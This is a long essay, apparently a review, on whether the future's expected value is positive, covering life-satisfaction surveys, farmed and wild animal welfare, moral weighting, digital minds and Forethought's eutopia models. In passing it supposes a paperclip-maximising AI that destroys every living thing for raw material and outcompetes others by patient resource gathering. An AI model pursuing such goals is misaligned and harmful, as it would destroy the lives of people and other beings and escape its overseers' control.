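The largest body of evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for 147 countries in 2023–2025, ranging from 7.76 in Finland to 1.45 in Afghanistan, with China at 6.07 and India at 4.54. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, an online analysis, pooled the results for 142 countries in 2020 and found a world average of 5.14.

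An average of 5.14 doesn't show that the average life is good, because nothing on the ladder marks the point at which good and bad balance. Researchers call this the neutral point and have tried to find it by asking people. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The table applies some of them to the 2020 distribution, with shares interpolated from its published deciles.

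| Neutral point | How researchers elicited it | Share of people below it | Average life compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya: where is life worse than dying? | about 4% | +4.58 |
| 2.54 | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK: choices between policies that save people from non-existence | about 20% | +2.60 |
| 2.82 | Average of the eight estimates | about 22% | +2.32 |
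| 5.30 | 128 people in the UK: where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | about 51% | −0.16 |
| 6.05 | 101 people, probably in the UK: what is the least acceptable level for living another year? | about 60% | −0.91 |

Six of the eight estimates lie below 2.6, which would make the average human life comfortably good. The two high estimates come from questions about being satisfied or finding a year acceptable, while the low ones come from questions about death or non-existence. Neither kind of question is clearly right. People may call a bad life better than dying because they fear death or have children to look after, so the lowest estimates could be too low. But a neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of a large part of humanity would be bad.

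Dupret and Plant suggest that the right neutral point depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the natural zero is the middle of a happiness scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is people's own judgement of their lives, they may be entitled to decide where zero lies. The two approaches could be compatible, since people might think that a life at 2 on the satisfaction scale would contain about as much happiness as unhappiness.

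In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill could draw on only two small studies of the neutral point, the one from Ghana and Kenya and a British one that put it between 1 and 2. He tentatively suggested that about 10% of people have lives below neutral. The pooled distribution gives 6.4% if the neutral point is 0.95, roughly midway between the two studies' results. With most of the estimates that Dupret and Plant collected, the share would be more than twice as high.

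Researchers can also ask people about moments instead of whole lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a study that contacted Americans at random times through their phones and found an average happiness of 65 out of 100. Helliwell and colleagues report that positive emotions are about twice as frequent as negative ones worldwide. They average yes-or-no answers about laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting for positive emotions, and about worry, sadness and anger for negative ones. These answers don't record how strong the feelings were or how long they lasted, so a day of mild amusement counts as much as a day of grief.

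MacAskill's book also describes an experiment, unpublished at the time, with a less positive result. Three psychologists asked 8,500 people, at random moments, whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if the outcome would be the same and they would miss only the experience. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their waking hours. *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), a blog post, calculates that this is about 23 years of an American adulthood and treats a wish to skip something as a judgement that it is worse than nothing. That interpretation may be too strong, because people making tea may just be impatient to drink it. Even if it is right, the remaining 60% of hours could easily outweigh the skipped ones, since the 40% figure doesn't measure how good or bad each hour was.

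People's behaviour weakly supports the same conclusion as the surveys. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list reasons why someone with a bad life might stay alive, including duties to family, fear of hell and fear of surviving an attempt with a disability. But they also point out that suicide rates are 10 to 25 times higher among people with depression, so suicide does seem to track how bad life is.

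All of this concerns typical lives, but a few terrible ones could outweigh many good ones. If 90% of people have lives worth +1 each, humanity's total is negative if the other 10% average below −9. How to compare such lives depends partly on ethical theory, and Mogensen notes that some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think the suffering in human lives makes them not worth starting. The surveys also miss some of the people who fare worst. The World Poll excludes children under 15, and no survey can interview people who died early. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that total human welfare is currently positive on a large majority of consequentialist views. That seems reasonable, although the evidence barely constrains the size of the surplus.

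### Are farmed animals' lives bad?

According to Our World in Data (2024), factory farms commonly take newborn calves from their mothers, castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, and raise meat chickens that grow so fast that many struggle to stand after six weeks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that pigs and hens often spend weeks barely able to move, and that farmers have no financial reason to meet an animal's social and emotional needs. But farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and centuries of breeding have made them calmer than wild ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life on a factory farm is probably worse than no life at all.

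Experts disagree about the welfare of particular species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the book *Compassion by the Pound*, which rates welfare as negative for caged hens and pigs but positive for beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and meat chickens. The rating for meat chickens matters most because chickens make up close to nine-tenths of the land animals slaughtered. If it is right, the average land animal raised for food may have a life worth living. Other experts reject this rating, partly because these birds may be in pain for the last two weeks of a very short life.

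Researchers know still less about farmed fish, even though they outnumber farmed land animals. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, put the number killed in 2019 at 124 billion, nine times as many as in 1990. Fishing boats take many more from the sea. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, put that number at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year. Those fish belong with wild animals in the sum, because people kill them but do not raise them.

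Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests that the suffering animal farming directly causes may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries, so the world may be no better overall than it was before. This claim is about the change in total wellbeing. The total for humans and farmed animals could still be positive if people's lives are good enough, and it might have been positive all along.

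### Are wild animals' lives bad?

The main argument for pessimism comes from how small animals reproduce. If a fish lays a million eggs in her life and the population is stable, on average two of her offspring survive to replace her and her mate. The other 999,998 die first, mostly soon after hatching. If each of these short lives is worth −0.001 and each surviving adult's life is worth +100, the total for her offspring is about 200 − 1,000 = −800. Most small animals belong to species with many short-lived offspring, which biologists call r-selected.

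The argument has weak points. A hatchling that dies before it can feel anything adds nothing to the sum, and if none of the dead hatchlings could feel, the brood above would be worth +200. Very short lives also count for little unless dying is intense enough to make up for their brevity. And we may misjudge what conditions are like for other species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that a person would be cold in Antarctica where a polar bear wouldn't. They set disease, parasites, hunger and predators against eating, mating and social life, and say we know too little to judge. They still expect the sum to be negative on most welfarist views, and more so the more weight one gives to small animals. People tend to picture large mammals, which lead relatively good lives but make up a tiny share of all animals.

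In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) lists a similar argument, that evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness because it selects for copying genes, regardless of the effect on the animals that carry them. He also lists the reply that the apparent excess of suffering may come from our tendency to overemphasise it when we evaluate a life.

### How the weighting changes the sign

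Brauner and Grosse-Holz put these considerations into a mathematical model of a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space. The expected value of that future is positive when the model weights beings by their neuron count, but negative when it weights them by the square root of that count.

A human has about 86 billion neurons, and a fruit fly has very roughly a millionth as many. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, a fly has one-millionth the weight of a human. Using the square root of neuron count instead raises the fly's weight to one-thousandth of a human's, so a million flies count as much as a thousand people rather than one.

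Now suppose that humans have an average welfare of +1 and flies −1. For each human, the sum is 1 minus the number of flies per human times the weight of a fly:

| Flies per human | Weighted by neuron count | Weighted by square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9999 | +0.9 |
| 100,000 | +0.9 | −99 |
| 100 million | −99 | −99,999 |

The choice of weighting changes the sign only in the middle row. The sum is positive under both weightings with fewer than a thousand flies per human, and negative under both with more than a million. Today there are at least 100 million insects per human, so in this simplified example a future with the same mix of creatures as today would be bad under either weighting. For the result to be positive, animals would have to become much rarer relative to people, or their lives would have to improve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio to fall, and their model includes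 inputs for how far it falls and for the probability that people eventually improve wild animals' lives. They have little confidence in either input, or in the figures for insects' moral weight and welfare, and say that changing these inputs could reverse the sign again.

The next table applies the same method to the present world. It sets humanity's combined weight at 1 and uses round neuron counts for illustration, since real counts vary widely within each group.

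| Beings | Number alive | Neurons each | Combined weight by neuron count | Combined weight by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 86 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Farmed land animals | 31 billion | 200 million | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Farmed fish | 111 billion | 10 million | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Wild vertebrates | 80 trillion | 10 million | 1.2 | 110 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 10,000 | 150 | 430,000 |

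If wild animals are left out, the human term is larger than the farmed-animal term in both columns. By neuron count, farmed animals would have to be about 90 times as far below neutral as people are above it to cancel out humanity. By the square root of neuron count, they would have to be only about three times as far below, which is quite possible if the average person is only slightly above neutral and the average chicken is in pain.

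Wild animals dominate both columns once they are included. A commenter on McKay and Shah's forecast reached a similar result with separate estimates for each group. The commenter estimated that soil ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes (microscopic worms) together have 1.76 × 10^23 neurons, about 250 times as many as all humans. Under square-root weighting, the commenter also estimated that these soil animals' total welfare is negative and about two billion times as large as that of all farmed fly larvae and mealworms, which is also negative.

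So the sign of the present total depends mostly on creatures that may have no experience at all, and we know almost nothing about any experience they do have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the weight could reflect how confident we are that an animal is conscious, and they cite an estimate of 80% for cows. With a 1% probability for soil arthropods, their combined weight would fall to about 1.5 by neuron count and 4,300 by square root, which is still more than humanity's. McKay and Shah see growing evidence of a non-negligible chance that insects and shrimps are sentient, but say that we know very little about what farmed ones experience. No measurement yet shows how the intensity of an experience depends on neurons, so the data don't favour neuron count, its square root or any other measure.

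### Which way things have been going

The usual case for optimism relies more on the direction of the total than on its present level. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) sets out the evidence, though it goes on to question the inference that the future will be good. People live much longer than they used to, and fewer children die of infections. More people have clean water, enough food and well-built houses, and violence has perhaps declined. Moral concern also seems to have widened. The philosopher Peter Singer describes a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, which has grown from the tribe to include all of humanity. Excluding some group from the circle made many past atrocities possible, so its growth seems to be a kind of moral progress. If the circle kept growing, it would reach farmed animals and perhaps wild ones.

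Rising income and longer lives have not always brought more happiness. Anthis notes that Americans' answers to a long-running survey question about happiness have hardly changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Worldwide, Helliwell and colleagues find that life evaluations rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and fell significantly in 41. But they fell in fifteen Western industrial countries and rose in only four, and negative emotions are becoming more common in every region. If more wealth stops making people happier once they are comfortable, economic growth alone won't raise human welfare indefinitely.

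Faunalytics finds that the number of land animals slaughtered rose by about 1.85% between 2023 and 2024, while the human population rose by 0.87%. If farmed animals' lives are bad and stay equally bad, average human welfare would have to rise by about 1% a year for total human welfare to grow as fast as total farmed animal suffering. McKay and Shah expect the number of meat chickens, farmed fish, shrimps and insects killed each year to grow from about 1.6 trillion in 2023 to 5.9 trillion in 2033, with invertebrates making up as much as 95% of the total. The insect figure is very uncertain because many insect farming companies may fail.

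Most people express concern for farm animals' welfare, yet meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that indirect questioning suggests the concern may be weaker than people claim. They find the examples of a widening moral circle convincing but see little hard evidence for the trend. They also mention a few cases in which the circle seems to have narrowed. Factory farming spread in the twentieth century, when many countries also gave women the vote and ended colonial rule, so concern for people can widen while the treatment of animals gets worse.

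Forethought argues that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid inherited rank. Often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. Forethought blames prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, which suggests that a rich future could contain similar wrongs. But a number of these practices have since ended or become much rarer, which shows that societies can correct serious mistakes.

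A rising trend would not by itself make the total positive. If the total was −100 two centuries ago and is −50 now, the world has improved a lot but still contains more bad than good. To infer a good future, we must assume either that the total is already above zero or that it will keep rising long enough to get there.

### Can we trust the trend?

Anthis points out that many people of the past would be unhappy with how morality changed after their deaths. We judge the change by standards that it produced. Suppose that moral opinion wandered at random, with each generation moving a little way from the last in no particular direction. People at the end would generally find that the further back they looked, the more opinions differed from their own. This would look to them like steady progress towards the truth, and people at the end of a completely different path would see the same thing.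 So we should expect to approve of modern values more than old ones whether or not there has been any progress.

This objection is weaker against improvements that people in the past would have recognised, such as lower child mortality, since medieval parents wanted their children to live. The moral circle also seems to have repeatedly widened to include more people, which would be less likely if moral views had drifted at random. But we may have picked that measure of progress because we do well on it, and a medieval Christian who measured progress by piety would see a long decline.

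Another bias arises because only survivors can look back. Suppose people on a hundred planets developed nuclear weapons, and the weapons destroyed civilisation on ninety of them within a century. Historians on the other ten would all find that their people had avoided total war, and some might credit a growing love of peace. A surviving planet's record of violence is therefore weak evidence of how likely that record was. Anthis adds that humanity may have achieved some of its gains by taking on greater risks of global catastrophe, such as those from nuclear weapons and climate change. If such a catastrophe happens, the gains will have been temporary.

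The reasons for past progress may not apply to the beings who matter most in the future. Anthis observes that self-interest often favoured treating people better, for example because human rights enlarged the supply of labour. Enslaved people, workers and women could also organise, argue and resist, which chickens and fish cannot do. If the moral circle widened mainly because excluded groups had something to offer or could pose a threat, we should expect it to stop before it reaches creatures with no such power. It may go further if it widened because people found good arguments for including others. Both causes probably contributed, and they are hard to tell apart in the historical record because the groups that gained most could speak for themselves.

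The historical record is also very short compared with the possible future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that we have 100,000 years of human existence to learn from, including 10,000 years of civilisation and 200 years of industry, while life could last another 500 million years on Earth and much longer elsewhere. Most of the gains in health and income came in the industrial period, and those 500 million years are 2.5 million times as long. Forecasts in other fields tend to fail even over decades. People who extrapolated in the same way in earlier centuries would probably have been wrong too, since they might have ignored animals or not known that there was anywhere beyond the Earth to settle.

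### Whether the future will resemble the present

Even perfect data on the present would be a poor guide if the future contains a different mix of beings. Some changes would make the sum more favourable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that people will greatly reduce or end animal farming, because moral concern is growing and plant-based or lab-grown meat should become cheaper than raising animals. They regard neither development as certain, since lab-grown meat is difficult to produce and consumers may refuse it. Wild populations have been shrinking, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* cites an estimate that the total mass of wild mammals halved between 1900 and 2000. Other planets, if settled, would probably have fewer wild animals per person than the Earth does, although settlers might introduce ecosystems to make them habitable.

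The largest difference between the present and the future may be digital minds. Forethought expects that if there are vast numbers of them, they will greatly outnumber biological beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave digital minds out of their extrapolation. They acknowledge that this may be too simple, because interstellar travel is so hard that a civilisation capable of it would probably be very unlike ours. If most future beings run on computers, the number of soil mites alive today will have little bearing on how good the future is.

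Digital minds might also lack some of the features that make pain so prominent in animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future, with several possible reasons why evolution favoured strong pain. Animals escape from pain quickly and try to prolong pleasure, so painful events are shorter and have to be more intense for an animal to learn as much from them. A single injury can prevent all the offspring an animal would have had, which is more than any single meal could add. Boredom and fullness stop an animal from enjoying one thing indefinitely when it should be doing something else. A designer of digital minds wouldn't need to copy any of this, so the balance of pleasure and pain in animals is weak evidence about the balance in such minds.

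*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to suppose that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, and to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20% of the experts expected net welfare to be negative. These are opinions about a single decade, and nobody has yet been able to check them against the welfare of an actual digital mind. How such minds fare later will depend largely on what the people or machines that create them want.

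## Will future agents bring about good outcomes more often than bad ones?

The main theoretical argument for a positive expected value starts from what agents try to do, rather than from the present balance of good and bad. An agent here is any being that can act on its aims, including an AI. People often act to benefit themselves or someone else, and rarely act just to cause harm. If that remains true as people and their successors gain power over the world, they should produce more good than bad.

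### The argument from intentions

MacAskill gives a version of this argument in the ninth chapter of *What We Owe the Future*. Good things usually happen because somebody wanted them and had the means to bring them about, while bad outcomes are mostly by-products of other aims. Hardly anyone wants to damage the environment, for example, but many profitable activities damage it. Sadists and psychopaths are rare. We can therefore expect some future people to use their resources to make the world as good as they can, and very few to make it as bad as they can. MacAskill thinks that the worst possible futures are worse than the best ones are good, but that the best ones are enough more likely to give us some reason to think the future has positive expected value.

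Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. They are mainly interested in other-regarding preferences, which an agent would keep even if the outcome made no difference to the agent. A soldier who wants his enemies dead so that his side can take their land has a self-regarding preference. If he wants them dead out of hatred, his preference is other-regarding, so preferences of this kind need not be kind. Compared with ours, those of future agents could be:

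- **parallel**, if they value what we would value;
- **orthogonal**, if they value things that we are neutral about, and are neutral about what we value;
- **opposed** (Brauner and Grosse-Holz write "anti-parallel"), if they see value exactly where we see disvalue.

These are points on a spectrum, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to fall mostly between parallel and orthogonal. Agents who care about moral reflection will be able to do it better than we can, because they will probably be more intelligent and have more time, and new technology might let them sample what other beings experience. Agents who don't care about reflection might end up with almost any preferences, but there are so many possible preferences that ending up with the exact opposite of ours would be a remarkable coincidence. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It might destroy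 every living thing for raw material, but it has no aversion to flourishing life itself.

This reasoning about random drift doesn't address hatred and sadism, because they are already part of human nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy if this required no sacrifice, while far fewer have a general wish for suffering. Societies also have rules against hurting people but not against helping them, which discourages harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that the balance is hard to quantify and that the argument is less reassuring for anyone whose considered values differ greatly from other people's.

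### Which premise carries the conclusion

The argument needs four premises:

1. Future agents will be able to shape the world according to their preferences.
2. A considerable part of what they want will be other-regarding.
3. Those other-regarding preferences will be parallel to ours far more often than opposed.
4. The good that agents do on purpose will outweigh the harm they do without meaning to.

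The first three premises could all be true and the mean still negative, because agents might use most of their resources for purposes that are unrelated to anyone's welfare but cause harm as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that their conclusion rests on a belief that the rather good futures contain more net value than the rather bad ones contain net disvalue, which is a form of the fourth premise. They say it doesn't necessarily depend on a belief that most futures will be good.

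A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that agents spend a share p of all resources on aims parallel to ours, a share r on opposed aims, and the remaining share q on aims to which our values are irrelevant. A unit of resources produces +1 if someone spends it on doing good and −1 if someone spends it on doing harm. A unit spent on anything else does incidental harm of h. The average value per unit is then

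p − r − qh

In the table, r is one-fortieth of p, the ratio Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed when they estimated how much existing suffering our descendants might relieve. The other figures are illustrative.

| Incidental harm per unit (h) | 10% of resources spent on doing good | 1% of resources spent on doing good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.097 | +0.0088 |
| 0.01 | +0.089 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1 | +0.008 | −0.089 |

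Opposed preferences make little difference here. Removing them would raise p − r in the first column from 0.0975 to 0.1. This assumes that cruelty is no more effective per unit than kindness, which may be wrong. The sign of the mean depends on h and on the share of resources spent on doing good. If altruists control a tenth of all resources, the mean turns negative when indifferent activity does more than about 11% as much harm per unit as deliberate altruism does good. If they control a hundredth, the threshold is about 1%.

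Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect h to be small. Future altruists could build minds to be happy, whereas indifferent agents would build minds to do a job, and any suffering would be a side effect. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of conscious experience is intense. Minds designed for intense experience might therefore produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed for work.

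Critics have replied that good may be harder to produce than bad. Many people who think about the long-term future believe that value is complex, so that a really good life must combine pleasure with things like knowledge, friendship and autonomy. Many of them would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. But intense pain seems bad enough on its own. If so, a unit of resources produces less good than the calculation assumes, and incidental harm matters more in comparison. Agents whose values were close to ours but missed one ingredient might produce little that we would value, while still causing ordinary suffering. Anthis lists this complexity asymmetry among the considerations that could change the estimate, and says he has never heard anyone believe the opposite. The argument doesn't apply if simple happiness is enough for a good life.

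### Harm without malice

Factory farming is the standard example of great harm that nobody wanted for its own sake. The technologies behind it satisfy a preference for eating meat, and the suffering is a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give slavery and wars over resources as other examples. They judge that all three harmed the victims more than they benefited those who caused the harm.

Anthis notes that the two greatest sources of disvalue today, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals, are both arguably unintentional. That fits the claim that people want good more than bad, but it also suggests that what people want matters less than optimists think. Intentions may even matter less than they used to, since factory farming and our ability to help wild animals are both new. One could also call both harms intentional, since people could do much to reduce them and choose not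 to.

Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's point that people sometimes benefit others as an end and rarely harm them as an end. But they argue that another asymmetry counteracts this one, because it is easier in practice to harm than to benefit. Accidents are therefore more likely to hurt than to help, and so are the side effects of what people do for themselves and those close to them. A healthy body, for instance, depends on many parts working together, so an unplanned change is much more likely to damage it than improve it. This is a reason to think that h in the calculation above is greater than zero, but it doesn't show by how much. Some side effects are also good, as when trade between two people makes strangers better off. And agents with powerful tools might be able to prevent most incidental harm with little effort, if any of them wanted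 to.

Even people with good intentions can work against each other. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, and some animal advocates want to reduce the suffering in them. The two groups may recommend opposite policies on habitat destruction, even though neither wants what the other hates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such disputes leave far more room for compromise than directly opposed goals would, for instance by using biotechnology to make animals suffer less within an intact ecosystem. A less hopeful view is that any civilisation that survives and spreads will probably be biased towards creating more life, including life that contains a great deal of suffering. For this reason, one critic would put the ratio of helpful to harmful efforts at no more than 10 to 1. On Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other figures, the ratio would have to be 21 to 1 for our descendants to relieve as much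 suffering as they caused.

The first premise, about power, is also open to doubt. The incentives of corporations and governments can differ from what the people in them want, and Anthis points out that many of those who committed atrocities said they had good intentions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that economic and political systems often produce outcomes that few people prefer. They expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements, but to the extent that they are wrong, the world will look as though its rulers had orthogonal preferences even if the rulers don't.

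### Beings without power

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly confident that the agents who hold power will live good lives, because these agents will use their tools to get what they want for themselves. Since war is destructive, even agents who don't care about each other gain from compromise. A civilisation that has avoided extinction long enough to settle space is also likely to be good at coordination. Critics point out that game theory gives several reasons why rational agents may still fail to make deals that would benefit them all.

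However, agents may be a small minority of future beings. They might create many other beings to use, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz call sentient tools. These could include farmed animals, insects that settlers release to make a planet habitable, robots that can feel, and minds simulated for research or entertainment. If digital minds outnumber everyone else, the average value of the future may depend mostly on how well these tools fare.

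Nobody knows how well a digital mind would fare if its designers gave no thought to its welfare, and animals are a poor guide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore base their hope on designers who care a little. They think that avoiding most of the suffering would reduce productivity only slightly, so weak concern could make a large difference, unless suffering turned out to be very important for doing the work well.

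Factory farming has grown even though many people care about animals, which gives reason to doubt that weak concern is enough to prevent bad outcomes. Digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens, since they might have no face or voice.

Anthis describes two possible futures. In one, most moral patients (beings whose lives can go well or badly for them) are also agents, so they can leave bad situations and defend their interests. This could happen if sentience isn't useful for most work, because builders could then make tools that feel nothing. In the other, most beings who can suffer are not agents and have no say in how they live. Anthis says people might create such beings for labour, scientific experiments, safaris or war games. Which future is likelier depends partly on whether the capacity to suffer helps a mind do its job, and nobody knows that yet.

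### Would concern for others survive competition?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that altruism evolved as a shortcut. Our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives, where helping others often spread one's own genes, but they couldn't work out in each case whether it would. People who enjoyed helping therefore had an advantage. Agents who plan better could limit their cooperation to what benefits them. After many generations of competition, the only agents left might be those that want power for themselves and their descendants.

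Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Paul Christiano's reply that competition will select for patience, not selfishness. A patient altruist knows that gathering resources now will allow more good later, and will compete as hard as an egoist in the meantime. Carl Shulman adds that in a race to settle space, agents who want to create value would be only slightly slower than agents who care only about expansion. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, finds Christiano's argument valid but doubts that very patient altruists will have an advantage over corporations and governments that plan for the medium term. He observes that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. Future generations might also agree to stop competing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that other-regarding preferences could end up anywhere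 from absent to stronger than they are now.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a similar effect in the growth of wealth and population. People who care about later generations have more reason to save, and perhaps to have children. If a group's wealth grows 1% a year faster than everyone else's, its relative wealth will be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. But this helps only if nobody makes the most important decisions before patient people have had time to get rich. The effect also favors any patient agent, whether its values are good or bad. That includes the paperclip-making AI, and might include a dictator who has found a way to live for thousands of years.

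### Anthis's list of arguments

Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and later MacAskill, relied on too few of the available considerations. His own essay lists six arguments for a positive expected value of human expansion into space and six against. Several arguments on one side are the reverse of arguments on the other.

| For a positive value | Against |
|---|---|
| Humanity has reduced violence, oppression, disease and poverty | Humanity has a very bad record of harming people and animals |
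| People want good more than bad, and technology lets them achieve more of what they want | Desires for power, status and novelty lead people to harm others |
| Evolution can favour altruism and self-sacrifice | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings who can suffer may mostly be able to protect themselves | Beings who can suffer may mostly be powerless |
| Agents gain from cooperating | Agents can threaten to cause suffering |
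| Future beings may discover moral facts and act on them | Even rich people can be very unhappy |

Anthis gave each argument, along with others that could point either way, a subjective score for its strength, then added up the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often the methods gave each result, not probabilities that the future will be good or bad. Many of the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Anthis urges readers to make their own estimates and not to rely much on his. His tally mainly shows that someone can take the arguments for optimism seriously and still reach a negative answer after considering the others.

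### Do today's intentions predict later ones?

Another, agnostic response to MacAskill is that most people mean well now, but this is weak evidence about beings who may live a million years from now. Everyone in recorded history has had roughly the same kind of brain. Our willingness to cooperate with strangers and improve our communities depends on that brain, and people will probably learn to alter it.

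Small changes to people's minds could accumulate in unexpected ways. Suppose people make themselves less anxious, and this also makes them more impulsive. These more impulsive people will choose the next changes, and they may accept risks that we would not. Governments might want citizens to conform more, and a more conformist society might become more hostile to outsiders and then choose still more conformity. Digital minds would be easier to edit and copy than brains, so this could happen faster. A world government might prevent it, but it would need to hold so much power for so long that the future would depend on the character of whoever ran it.

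The agnostic reply makes the second and third premises much less certain, but it gives no particular reason to expect future agents' preferences to be opposed to ours. If minds change in unpredictable directions, most should end up with preferences orthogonal to ours, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz say of random drift. The outcome then depends on how much harm these indifferent agents cause as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. An agnostic about intentions still needs a view about side effects, and someone who thinks these are usually harmful is leaning towards pessimism.

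### How much value would good intentions miss?

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought paper by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, concludes that future agents may achieve only a small part of the value that is possible, even if they mean well. It defines a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half.

To show how far a pleasant future could fall short of the best one, Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital beings. But if value is proportional to the resources put to good use, this society achieves only a tiny fraction of what it could. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view even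 an ideal civilisation that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future.

Settling more of space wouldn't make the future good if people used it badly. They might fill it with machines that feel constant bliss when a good life also requires knowledge and friendship, or with rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. They could deny rights to digital minds that deserve them, or give digital minds so many votes that human values disappear. A tolerant society might still ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

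Forethought captures this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the mean of the product is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

Only a quarter of futures score above 0.034, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. A future that does well on four factors still gets a low score if the fifth is very low.

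The model can't produce a negative mean, because no factor can fall below zero. Suppose that one of the five, average welfare, could be negative. Since the factors are independent and the other four each have a mean of 1/2, the mean of the product is (1/2)⁴, or one-sixteenth, of the mean of average welfare. The other four factors reduce the size of the mean but can't change its sign. *No Easy Eutopia* is therefore mostly about the size of the mean. A common-sense utopia may be only a tiny fraction as good as the best possible future, but it is far better than extinction.

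Views on which goodness has an upper limit but badness doesn't are an exception, if they count good and bad things separately. If a single star system of happy people takes us halfway to that limit, a civilisation across 10²² stars can add at most about as much again. Bad things in one star system would then be enough to rule out a mostly-great future, and bad things in a few more systems would make the total negative. On such views, the total is positive only if future people eliminate bad things almost completely.

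### Convergence and trade

Future people could still reach a small target if they aimed at it. Forethought thinks it unlikely, however, that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People with different moral outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but mostly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As people get better at producing exactly what they want, a life designed for pleasure will look less like a life designed to satisfy preferences. Some present agreement is also the result of pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after the United States government pushed it to do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

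Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and find new arguments. But people might ask them only how to get what they already want, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Even then, the correct view might seem so strange that few would want to follow it. If there are no such facts, there is no obvious reason for people's values to converge, even after careful reflection. Two people who both wanted to maximise happiness might still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

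Disagreement about what is valuable can lower the expected value of the future without making it negative. A person who values only bliss would usually see a civilisation of scholars and artists as a waste of resources, so they would rate it below the best outcome without giving it negative value.

Forethought is more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that both sides think improve the world. If most people want a common-sense utopia, they could have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority who want as much total welfare as possible. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care about pleasure and people who care about wisdom might also agree to create beings with plenty of both. Trade could affect whether the expected value is positive, as well as how large it is, because a minority who cared about digital minds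 could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well. If good treatment takes few resources, a small minority could be enough.

Trade works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. It also requires the minority to own something and be allowed to use it, but a small group might take all the power, or a majority might ban what the minority values. Bargaining also makes threats possible, and Forethought warns that spending even a small share of resources on carrying them out could cancel much of the gain or make the future worse than extinction.

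### What would very rich agents spend their money on?

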